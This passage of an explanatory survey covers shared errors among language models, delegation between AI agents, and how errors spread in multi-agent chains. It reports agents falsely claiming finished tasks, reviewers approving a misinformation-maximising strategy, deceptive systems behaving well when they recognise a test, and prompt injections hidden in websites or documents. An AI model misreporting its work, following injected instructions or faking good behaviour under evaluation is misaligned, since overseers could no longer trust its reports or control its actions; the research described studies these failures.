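| **HuggingFace leaderboard** | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| **Stanford's Helm leaderboard** | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreeing on errors more often than random guessers would is weak evidence that models are alike, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, while a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture 8. So both the maker and the accuracy of models affect how often they agree,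 and which has the larger effect depends on the set of models.

The Helm results also suggest that uneven progress keeps systems somewhat different. In the same statistical model, a strong and a weak system agreed on errors about 16 points less often than two strong systems did. If the weaker systems catch up, some of this variety will disappear.

Company names can also be a misleading guide to whether models differ. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

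Researchers simulated a job market to see what effect shared judgments could have. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that increase is reasonable, because a poor applicant should do badly everywhere, but a comparison with human ratings showed that the models also shared errors.

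Goel and colleagues constructed a more careful measure, which they call CAPA. In simplified form, it is

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *a* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 64 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so *e* is about 0.65. If the two models actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, κ is 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

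One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could still explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error.

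Models can become more accurate while their errors become more alike. If each model's error on a question is the sum of a part shared by all models, with variance *S*, and an independent part of its own, with variance *U*, the correlation between two models' errors is *S*/(*S* + *U*). With *S* = 1 and *U* = 3, the correlation is 0.25. If better training cuts *U* from 3 to 1/3 and leaves *S* unchanged, total error variance falls by two thirds and the correlation rises to 0.75. Adlam and Pennington, among others, found in 2020 that as neural networks grow beyond a certain size, the results of separate training runs differ less. But they studied networks that share a design, so their findings don't establish that rival developers' models converge.

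In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from one company. When the agents received misleading information, tracking error (deviation from a benchmark) was five to seven times as high as with random noise alone. Real markets have features that could weaken or strengthen this effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how varied a group of models is, so auditors should compare what the models do.

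One result from forecasting deserves less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters' errors correlate simply because they are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses by independently scattering their guesses around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the formula above, *S* is 0.25 and *U* is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Real questions are more predictable than coin tosses, but the models' figures mean little without a comparison with independent forecasters. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the models' training data.

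### Similar answers to open questions

Multiple-choice tests restrict what a model can write. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as a motto for a social media page or a metaphor about time. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

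Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison with random pairs. An answer about an invented religion and one about oxygen will look dissimilar whoever writes them, because their subjects differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as that time is a river and that time is a thief. Even these pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

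This explains much of the original result but not all of it. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The metaphors about time were repetitive. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, the labels included a river for 90 per cent of the original answers and 81 per cent of a new set from 15 models.

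However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so when given the same request. Kim and colleagues quote a finding by Wenger and Kenett that, on creative tasks, language models' answers resemble one another far more than people's do. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling images made its answers more varied and the most common idea less dominant, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users can therefore reduce some of the likeness through prompting, without retraining the model.

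### From shared errors to shared goals

Most of Hubinger's consequences require models to have similar goals, which none of these studies measured. Two agents can make all the same mistakes and still have opposite goals. If Ruth's and Owen's assistants run on one model, both may misread the booking system in the same way while each tries to get the lift for its own household. Two agents from different developers can also make very different mistakes while both work to raise the same company's profit.

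Shared errors are better evidence that models have similar goals if the errors and the goals have the same cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists three possible causes of shared errors: training data from the same internet, similar fine-tuning on human ratings, and similar architecture. Two models that learned the same wrong date from the same website may have nothing else in common. Fine-tuning on human ratings is more relevant, because developers use it to shape what a model tries to do. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. This is weak evidence that the fine-tuning makes models alike, and it concerns answers to test questions rather than goals.

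A more direct test would be to give models from several developers tasks in which following the instructions conflicts with getting a high score, and record whether the models disobey in the same cases. Matching behaviour would still not prove that the models share the same goals. Two systems might both cheat to get a high score for their own principals, and a deceptive system might behave well because it recognised the test.

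Shared errors can do harm even when the systems have no shared goal. One flaw in a widely used model can reach thousands of applications, and a backup model from another provider helps less if it fails on the same cases. Shared errors also weaken checks by one agent on another and votes among several agents. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that all systems will be equally aligned, or that they will stay quiet and then act together.

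## How one AI agent delegates to another

When AI agents differ in ability, a weaker agent can often get a better result by passing part of its task to a stronger one, and a stronger agent can save money by passing routine work to a weaker one. In either case, the delegating agent has to decide how much freedom to give the other agent and how to check its work.

### What counts as delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) developed a theory of delegation for software agents. They classified delegation partly by how precisely the delegator specifies the task, whether the delegatee may pass it on, and who checks the result. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) restates the theory with a very broad definition, in which an agent delegates when it needs or likes another agent's action and includes that action in its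 own plan.

This definition doesn't require an agreement. Suppose Ruth's assistant learns that Owen's assistant will reserve a parking space all day, and plans to park Ruth's van there after Owen's van leaves. Ruth's assistant is relying on Owen's assistant without having asked it for anything. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. In strict delegation, the delegatee knows that the delegator relies on it and accepts the task.

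A narrower definition suits agents that sign contracts and spend money for people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is permission to act, for example to ask removal firms for quotes in Ruth's name. Responsibility is the duty to get the quotes, and accountability means having to answer for them if they are wrong. The delegator remains accountable too, so Ruth's assistant still has to answer to her for quotes that another agent collected.

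Calling a tool usually transfers none of this. A currency converter, for example, makes no decisions, and Tomašev and colleagues leave out work that a simple subroutine could do. In practice, calling a tool can be hard to distinguish from delegating, because an agent may use the same interface to reach a converter and another agent.

Splitting a task isn't delegation either, since Ruth's assistant could divide the move into ten parts and do all ten itself. Giving an order is closer to delegation, but it becomes strict delegation only if the recipient accepts the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when the delegator specifies every action, and open when it specifies only a result, such as three quotes by Thursday.

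Open delegation is useful because the delegator often lacks local or up-to-date knowledge. It also means that two agents can carry out a plan that neither fully knows, since the delegator may not know how the delegatee does its part and the delegatee may not know the rest of the plan.

A delegatee with this much freedom may also do something other than what the delegator asked. The agent collecting Ruth's quotes might also book the cheapest firm, or it might collect no quotes because it decides she would be better off putting her furniture in storage. Falcone and Castelfranchi think such initiative can be valuable, because delegators sometimes ask for the wrong thing. But they warn that the more an agent can work out for itself, the less likely it is to do exactly what the delegator expected. A weak delegator may be unable to tell whether a much stronger delegatee has improved on the instructions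 or ignored them.

### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) introduced a standard procedure for finding a delegatee. Smith designed it for networks of computers in which no single computer had enough information to solve the whole problem. A computer with a task to hand over is the manager of that task, and a computer that takes it on is the contractor. The same computer can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another.

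Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some of its computers have plenty of processing power but no sensors, and others have sensors but little processing power. They find each other in four steps:

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in area A), the information that a bid must include (the bidder's position and the type of each sensor) and a deadline.
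2. Each eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received and, when it is idle, bids on the best one. The sensor computers prefer a nearby manager, so they wait until just before the deadline in case a nearer one turns up.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, either at the deadline or as soon as a bid is good enough. In the example, it picks several contractors to get a good spread of positions and sensor types, and tells each one which sensors to use.
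4. The contractor does the work and reports the result, sometimes with interim reports along the way. The manager can end the contract early, which also ends any subcontracts.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too and creates a delegation chain. No single computer's failure can stop the bidding, and if a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again. New computers can join just by listening and bidding, which would be convenient when developers release better agents every few weeks.

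Bidding takes a lot of messages, so a manager that already knows the right contractor can offer it the contract directly. Smith also made bids binding, so a computer that bids on several tasks may win them all and have to queue them. Letting winners refuse would avoid this, but would add at least one message to every contract. He recommended fairly large tasks, so that the effort of distributing the work doesn't cancel out the time saved.

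Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulation where every computer worked towards the same goal. The protocol has no prices, penalties or safeguards against bidders lying about their sensors, all of which agents need when they hire strangers.

### A central orchestrator or an open market

An orchestrator can assign work without bidding. It tracks every task and agent, and can cancel and reassign work when something goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues object that this makes everything depend on one agent, which may fail or become a bottleneck. They compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise well. They also doubt that a central register of agents, listing their skills and past work, could scale to the whole web.

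Tomašev and colleagues prefer a decentralised market in which delegators advertise tasks and agents bid for them, much as in Smith's protocol but with money. If an agent abandons a job, the delegator auctions it again, and the defaulting agent may have to pay any difference in price. Such markets can be unstable. Two barely qualified agents might pass a job back and forth, or one failure might trigger enough reassignments to overwhelm the market. To prevent this, they suggest waiting periods before agents can bid again and higher fees for frequent reassignment.

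They offer no measurements comparing the two arrangements. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run suggests that central coordination can work well when all the agents are near-copies with one principal. A market is more useful when the agents belong to different firms and their abilities keep changing, because the orchestrator's information about who is good at what would soon be out of date. The two can also be combined. For example, Ruth's assistant orchestrates her move and can hire agents from a market.

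### From task to contract

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes what such a market would need, from splitting up a task to accepting the finished work. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments that test the proposal. Ruth's move can illustrate how each step would work.

Ruth's assistant starts with the task "find a good removal firm", which is hard to check because "good" is partly a matter of taste. Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to keep splitting a task until the available agents can verify each part, a rule they call contract-first decomposition. The assistant might ask for a list of the furniture, three written quotes for Saturday, and proof that each firm has insurance, but it leaves the final choice to Ruth.

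This rule is sensible, but the whole task can fail even when every part passes its checks. All three quotes could be valid and still be for vans that are too wide for Ruth's street. Some work, such as open-ended research, may never divide into parts that are easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such work needs either a highly trusted delegatee or oversight that takes a lot of resources. Splitting a task can also hide a harmful purpose, because each agent sees only a part that looks harmless.

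The assistant then advertises the job of collecting quotes. Suppose it gets three bids: £5 from an agent that it expects to succeed 95 per cent of the time, £2 from one with an 80 per cent chance, and £6 from one with a 90 per cent chance. The assistant can drop the £6 bid, which is both more expensive and less reliable than the £5 bid. The other two are Pareto-optimal, and choosing between them depends on what a failure would cost Ruth. If it would cost her £20, both bids have an expected total cost of £6 (5 + 0.05 × 20 and 2 + 0.2 × 20). The more reliable agent is the better choice only if a failure would cost more than that. Real bids also differ in speed and in how much private information the agent needs to see.

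Before agreeing, the two agents can negotiate in ordinary language, so the delegatee can point out that the request is unclear or beyond its ability. Tomašev and colleagues worry that it may not do so, because language models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. A more capable delegator can make this problem worse by assuming the delegatee knows things it doesn't.

They want the agents to put the agreement into a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms automatically, for example by releasing payment once the work passes its check. The contract would also cover how often the delegatee reports, what data it may see, and whether it may hire others. It should protect both sides, so the quote-collecting agent would get compensation if Ruth cancelled her move. The contract could also name a backup agent to take over if the first misses a deadline.

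### Monitoring and reputation

Once work has started, Ruth's assistant can wait for the three quotes or monitor the job. Monitoring uses more resources but can catch a mistake before it spreads. The assistant can ask for updates or look for indirect signs of progress, such as new files in a shared folder. It may also be able to read the delegatee's reasoning, though Tomašev and colleagues note that what a model writes about its reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

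Privacy limits what the assistant can see, since the delegatee's owner may regard its methods as trade secrets. One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that an agent ran an agreed program correctly on confidential data, but it could not establish something subjective, such as whether a removal firm is pleasant to deal with.

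The quote collector hired an agent to check insurance. Ruth's assistant has no contract with that agent and may be unable to monitor it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the quote collector monitor the agent and send Ruth's assistant a signed report. The assistant would then judge how well the quote collector supervises others, perhaps using a certificate from an independent inspector. A signature proves who sent the report and that nobody has altered it, but the report can still be wrong.

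If something goes wrong, the response should depend on whether the damage can be undone. When an agent fails to get a quote, the assistant can give the job to another agent. When an agent is about to pay a deposit that Ruth can't get back, the assistant should stop it or ask Ruth.

Finished jobs add to an agent's reputation, which Tomašev and colleagues define as its public record. They distinguish this from trust, a delegator's belief that the agent will do a particular task properly. An agent with an excellent record of collecting quotes might still not be trusted with Ruth's deposit. New agents, or those with poor records, would have to work under low spending limits and close supervision.

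An agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with signed statements about particular skills. Even with these statements, uneven progress causes a problem, because when a firm replaces the model behind its agent, the agent's record describes the old model. Ignoring the record would be unfair to a firm that has improved its agent, but relying on it would be risky if the new model is worse at something.

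### Permissions along a chain

Ruth's assistant can read her email, see her calendar and make payments from her bank account. The agent that collects quotes needs only the furniture list, the two addresses and the date. The agent that checks insurance needs only the names of the firms. If *P* stands for the set of things an agent may do with Ruth's data and accounts, then

*P*(insurance agent) ⊂ *P*(quote agent) ⊂ *P*(assistant).

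Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation. One reason for it is that agents can be tricked. A removal firm's website might contain a hidden instruction to forward the customer's emails, an attack known as prompt injection. An insurance agent that follows that instruction can do little harm if it has no access to Ruth's email. Attenuation also limits the damage from mistakes, and Ruth's assistant doesn't have to trust every agent further down the chain with all of its own permissions.

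One way to enforce this is with a digital token that each agent can restrict further but can't expand. Ruth's assistant could issue a token for reading one folder, and the quote collector could narrow it to one document before passing it on. Tomašev and colleagues also want limits on which permissions an agent may grant, since an agent that is good at its own job can still be bad at judging others. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system should cancel its tokens along the whole chain.

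In *Overlaying Governance* (June 2026), Ibrahim and Li turn part of this into a formal system. They start from the weaknesses of OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. An OAuth token has fixed contents, and a long delegation chain would need several tokens nested inside one another. Their system instead keeps a live record of who has delegated to whom and checks it whenever an agent tries to act.

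Their system allows six kinds of delegation. Ruth could give her assistant all her own permissions, or only some of them. She could make the delegation depend on a condition, such as the assistant running on secure hardware, or set it to expire on Saturday night. She could require several people to approve it, as a couple with a joint account might. She could also limit the length of the delegation chain with a number *K*. If *K* is 0, her assistant could not delegate further, and if *K* is 1, it could hire the quote collector, but the quote collector could not hire the insurance agent.

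Depth limits also keep down the number of agents involved. If each agent may hire three others, *K* = 1 allows up to 3 agents beyond Ruth's assistant, while *K* = 3 allows up to 39. Depth limits don't stop one agent from hiring hundreds directly, which would need a separate limit. Ibrahim and Li leave depth limits out of their core model but explain how to add them as an option.

The model has an "envelope" for each agent, which is the set of resources it may use at that moment. An agent can open a document only if three conditions hold:

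- Some human has permission to open it.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that human to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system grants an agent access only if all three conditions are true, and that adding it to an existing system leaves humans' permissions unchanged. They do not prove that each delegation is narrower than the last. They leave the definition of "narrower" to whoever writes an organisation's rules, because it depends on the organisation, and name a formal treatment as future work.

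In the main example, a programmer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent. The planner lets one agent read a design document and another change the code. The document contains a malicious instruction to release the code. Even if the reading agent accepts the instruction, it can't release the code because it has no access to it.

This protection is real but incomplete. The reading agent could repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planner might then tell the coding agent to follow it. Every delegation in that chain would be valid. Permissions limit what each agent can do by itself, but they are no check on whether it has a good reason to use them.

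The extra checks seem fast enough to be practical. Ibrahim and Li tested them on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and nearly 800,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, about 30 per cent longer than without agents. The average rose to 2.2 times its level without agents because a few checks were slow. The tests measured speed, but not whether the system stopped real attacks. The design also assumes a central authority that all the agents accept, which is reasonable inside one company but harder to arrange in the open market that Tomašev and colleagues want.

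### Accepting the work

When the quotes arrive, Ruth's assistant has to decide whether to accept them. It can check them itself, which is easy if it only has to confirm that there are three and that they are for Saturday. For work it can't judge, it could pay an independent expert or require a cryptographic proof. It could also ask several agents and reward those that agree with the majority, but this is less reliable if the agents' models share errors.

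The insurance check needs an extra step, because Ruth's assistant did not hire the agent that did it. The quote collector has to verify that agent's work and pass on signed evidence. The assistant then examines the quotes, and also whether the quote collector checked the insurance properly. Each agent remains accountable to whoever hired it and can't escape by blaming a subcontractor. (How errors and liability build up along longer chains is a subject of its own.)

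Accepting the work releases the payment and adds to the delegatee's record. For work that is hard to judge, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the delegatee put down a deposit in advance. The contract treats the work as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If the agents can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. If Ruth discovers a mistake months later, it still counts against the delegatee's reputation.

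A deposit deters cheating only if it is large compared with what the cheat could gain. The paper gives an example bid with a 50-cent deposit on a five-dollar job. That might discourage careless work, but it wouldn't stop an agent trying to steal Ruth's bank details.

### When delegating is worth the cost

All these steps take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that short, low-risk and predictable tasks fall below a "complexity floor", so an agent should skip these steps and do the work directly.

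A simple calculation shows where the floor is. Let *V* be the value of getting a task right. The delegator would succeed with probability *p* at a cost of *c*. A delegatee would succeed with probability *q* for a price of *m*, and finding, instructing and checking it costs *h*. Delegating is better when

(*q* − *p*)*V* + *c* > *m* + *h*.

Suppose Ruth's assistant could check the firms' insurance itself with 90 per cent reliability for 50p. A specialist is 98 per cent reliable and charges 20p, but hiring and checking it costs another 60p. Delegating is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than £3.75, and a mistake could easily cost Ruth hundreds of pounds.

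If the two agents are equally good at the task, *q* equals *p*, and delegating is worthwhile only when it is cheaper or when it saves time that matters. If they differ in ability, delegating can also be worthwhile because it produces better results, which matter more when the task is more valuable.

But the overhead often grows too, because important work needs more thorough checks. Tomašev and colleagues think that for some critical tasks, the cost of monitoring an AI agent could make a human the cheaper choice. The calculation also assumes that the delegator knows *q*, but in practice the delegator has to estimate it from past records and the delegatee's claims about itself. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected agents to be most useful for tasks that the delegator lacks the knowledge or skill to do, but such a delegator often can't judge the result either. Delegation to a much stronger agent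 is therefore safest where checking the work is far easier than doing it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

### What existing protocols can do

Agents from different companies need a common format for their messages. Tomašev and colleagues compared their framework with four protocols in use in February 2026. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A). The other two, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), deal with payments and shopping.

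| | What it provides | What it lacked in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | A standard way for models to use tools and data, which makes their requests easy to log | Access narrowed to certain operations, support for long chains, reputation |
| **A2A** | "Agent cards" that list what an agent can do, task records and live status updates | Verification of finished work, a structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability |
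| **AP2** | Signed permission for an agent to spend money up to a limit | Checks on the quality of work, payment that depends on results |
| **UCP** | A common language for finding, choosing and buying products | Support for tasks that aren't purchases |

With A2A, Ruth's assistant could find an agent that collects quotes, give it the job and follow its progress. If the agent marked the job as complete, A2A would accept that without checking the work. The assistant's developer would have to add verification and a contract. AP2 could cap what the agent spent. Existing protocols covered discovery, communication and payment far better than verification and reputation.

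Tomašev and colleagues sketch some additions, such as a field in A2A's task records for the evidence a delegatee must provide. An agent that couldn't produce this evidence would have to turn down the job before starting. They also suggest a standard way to save unfinished work so another agent could take over partway through.

Later versions of these protocols may have filled some of the gaps. In June 2026, Ibrahim and Li noted that MCP required OAuth 2.1, a newer and more secure version of the standard. OAuth 2.1 can limit what an application does for a user, but it handles delegation as the older version did, so it has the same trouble with long chains of delegation.

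## Errors and responsibility along a chain of unequal agents

Ruth's assistant hired an agent to collect quotes, and that agent hired another to check insurance. If the insurance agent reads the wrong certificate and nobody notices, Ruth may book a firm that can't pay for a broken piano. Every extra agent adds another place where an error can go unnoticed.

Suppose a job passes through ten agents, each does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The whole job then succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95 to the power of ten is 0.60. Checking each step helps. If there are *n* steps, each agent makes a mistake with probability *p*, and a checker catches and corrects a share *d* of the mistakes, the chance of success is

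(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

| Check after each step | Chance that ten steps succeed | Longest chain that succeeds at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60% | 13 steps |
| **Catches 40% of mistakes** | 74% | 22 steps |
| **Catches 80% of mistakes** | 90% | 68 steps |

A checker might catch only 40 per cent of the delegatee's errors because it has the same blind spots. This is likely if both run on the same model and possible even if they don't, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

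The formula assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, that checkers never reject good work, and that a caught mistake always gets fixed. The independence assumption matters most. If all ten agents failed on the same 5 per cent of jobs and did every other job perfectly, the chain would succeed 95 per cent of the time without any checks. Shared mistakes among the workers can make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts. However, a check is less useful when the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker.

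When agents differ in ability, the weakest one can matter more than all the others. If nine agents in a chain are each right 99 per cent of the time and one is right 70 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 64 per cent of the time. Raising the weak agent to 90 per cent increases this to 82 per cent, while raising the other nine to 99.9 per cent increases it to only 69 per cent.

### How errors spread in a group

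In many groups, agents work in parallel and one agent combines their results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that a group of *n* agents working this way can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent, if mistakes are independent and any uncaught mistake spoils the combined result. With ten agents, each with a 5 per cent error rate, the group fails 8 times as often as a single agent if nobody checks the results, and 1.9 times as often if the combining agent catches 80 per cent of mistakes.

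Real groups don't follow the formula exactly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, tested 260 combinations of model, group structure and benchmark. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and about the same total budget of text.

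The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work separately and an aggregator combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks it. In a decentralised group, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid group has an orchestrator, and its workers also exchange some direct messages.

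| | Tasks solved | Error growth in the records of each run |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| **Independent** | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| **Decentralised** | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| **Hybrid** | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| **Centralised** | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The last column estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, judging by the text that the agents produced. It doesn't compare failure rates. A single agent already failed on 53 per cent of the tasks, so no group could have failed 17 times as often. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the groups' failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the averages in the table imply slightly lower figures, from 0.98 to 1.18. Error growth also didn't predict success once they took the groups' other features into account. Their results support having somebody check the work, but the 17.2 is a poor guide to how often an unchecked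 group gets the wrong answer.

The task mattered much more than the group's structure. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, centralised groups did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. In one task from that test, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though only the crafting was necessary. Across all tasks and structures, the average effect of using a group was close to zero.

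The most robust result was that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models solve more tasks alone, so groups may now help less often if the threshold still holds. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so comparisons on those two are rather noisy.

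An orchestrator can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error in a group of agents like an infection. In the model, errors multiply early on if

*βρ* > *δ*,

where *β* is how readily an error passes from one agent to another, *δ* is how readily agents drop it, and *ρ* measures how well connected the group is. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with nine workers, *ρ* is 3, so errors spread if *β* is more than a third of *δ*. In the accompanying tests, errors quickly reached nearly all the agents when messages went through a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups.

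This is compatible with the Google study, although the two seem to conflict. An orchestrator sees every agent's work, so it is well placed to catch mistakes. But the other agents all rely on what the orchestrator sends out, so a mistake it misses reaches the whole group.

### Why checks fail

Cemri and colleagues produced a widely used catalogue of these failures in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. The kinds fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. For example, Ruth's assistant might give the quote collector the wrong date, the quote collector might ignore a warning from the insurance agent, or the assistant might accept two quotes after asking for three.

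What appears to be an earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, with human experts labelling the failures. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better orchestration did not solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would not be enough either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically in a badly organised group. Results from newer models support only part of that prediction.

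Bad checking is particularly common in failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the catalogue to label runs with three models and looked for cases where an agent approved a wrong result.

| | Failed runs with a wrong approval | Successful runs with a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 66% | 14% |
| **Kimi K2** | 83% | 43% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 94% | 50% |

Part of this difference is true by definition, because a wrong final answer has usually passed a check. The successful runs are more informative. For two of the three models, at least four in ten successful runs also included a wrong approval, so either the group recovered or the mistake didn't affect the result.

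Later agents may assume that earlier ones did their job. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, and the pipeline still gave a confident answer. In another group, where agents criticised one another's estimates, pressure to agree eliminated one agent's correct minority view.

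An agent's report of its work can also be false. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control of a computer. Some researchers behaved normally and others tried to cause trouble. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't. Unsafe habits also spread from one agent to another. The study describes eleven selected cases, so it shows that these failures happen with realistic tools but doesn't measure how often.

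### When nobody watches the whole

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find a cheap move that doesn't start before nine, because her neighbour works nights. The assistant tells the quote collector to find the three cheapest slots on Saturday, and they all turn out to be at six in the morning. The quote collector followed its instructions exactly, but the assistant had left out the nine o'clock limit when it divided up the task.

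*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this happening to ethical limits. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic and the AI safety training programme MATS, gave twelve tasks to single agents and to groups of agents that all ran on Claude Opus 4.1. In every task, business success conflicted with ethical behaviour.

Ten of the tasks required a business proposal, each based on a US federal agency's case against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could grow its market share and profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending, and paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle the case. The other two were programming tasks. In one, the agents built a system to recommend news articles, and false stories attracted more views. In the other, they wrote a policy for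 deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model scored the proposals on business value and on how well they followed the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The programs' scores came from running them. On average, the groups scored higher on business and lower on ethics.

Groups scored 2.9 points lower than single agents for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Only about a fifth of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned full marks. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, groups still scored 2.3 points lower. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also gave the groups lower marks, 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

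The transcripts suggest how this happened. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. In a group, the manager split the problem up, and an agent responsible only for financial projections or web searches rarely considered who might get hurt. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails, then stopped writing to it and wrote the final proposal without it.

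Reviewers didn't help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved this strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes that someone else is responsible.

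They repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the groups scored on ethics than single agents did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Business proposals** | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **News recommendations** | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gap between single agents and groups almost disappeared in two settings, but the groups also lost most of their advantage in business. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in groups, so the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. How the agents were organised made little difference across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents.

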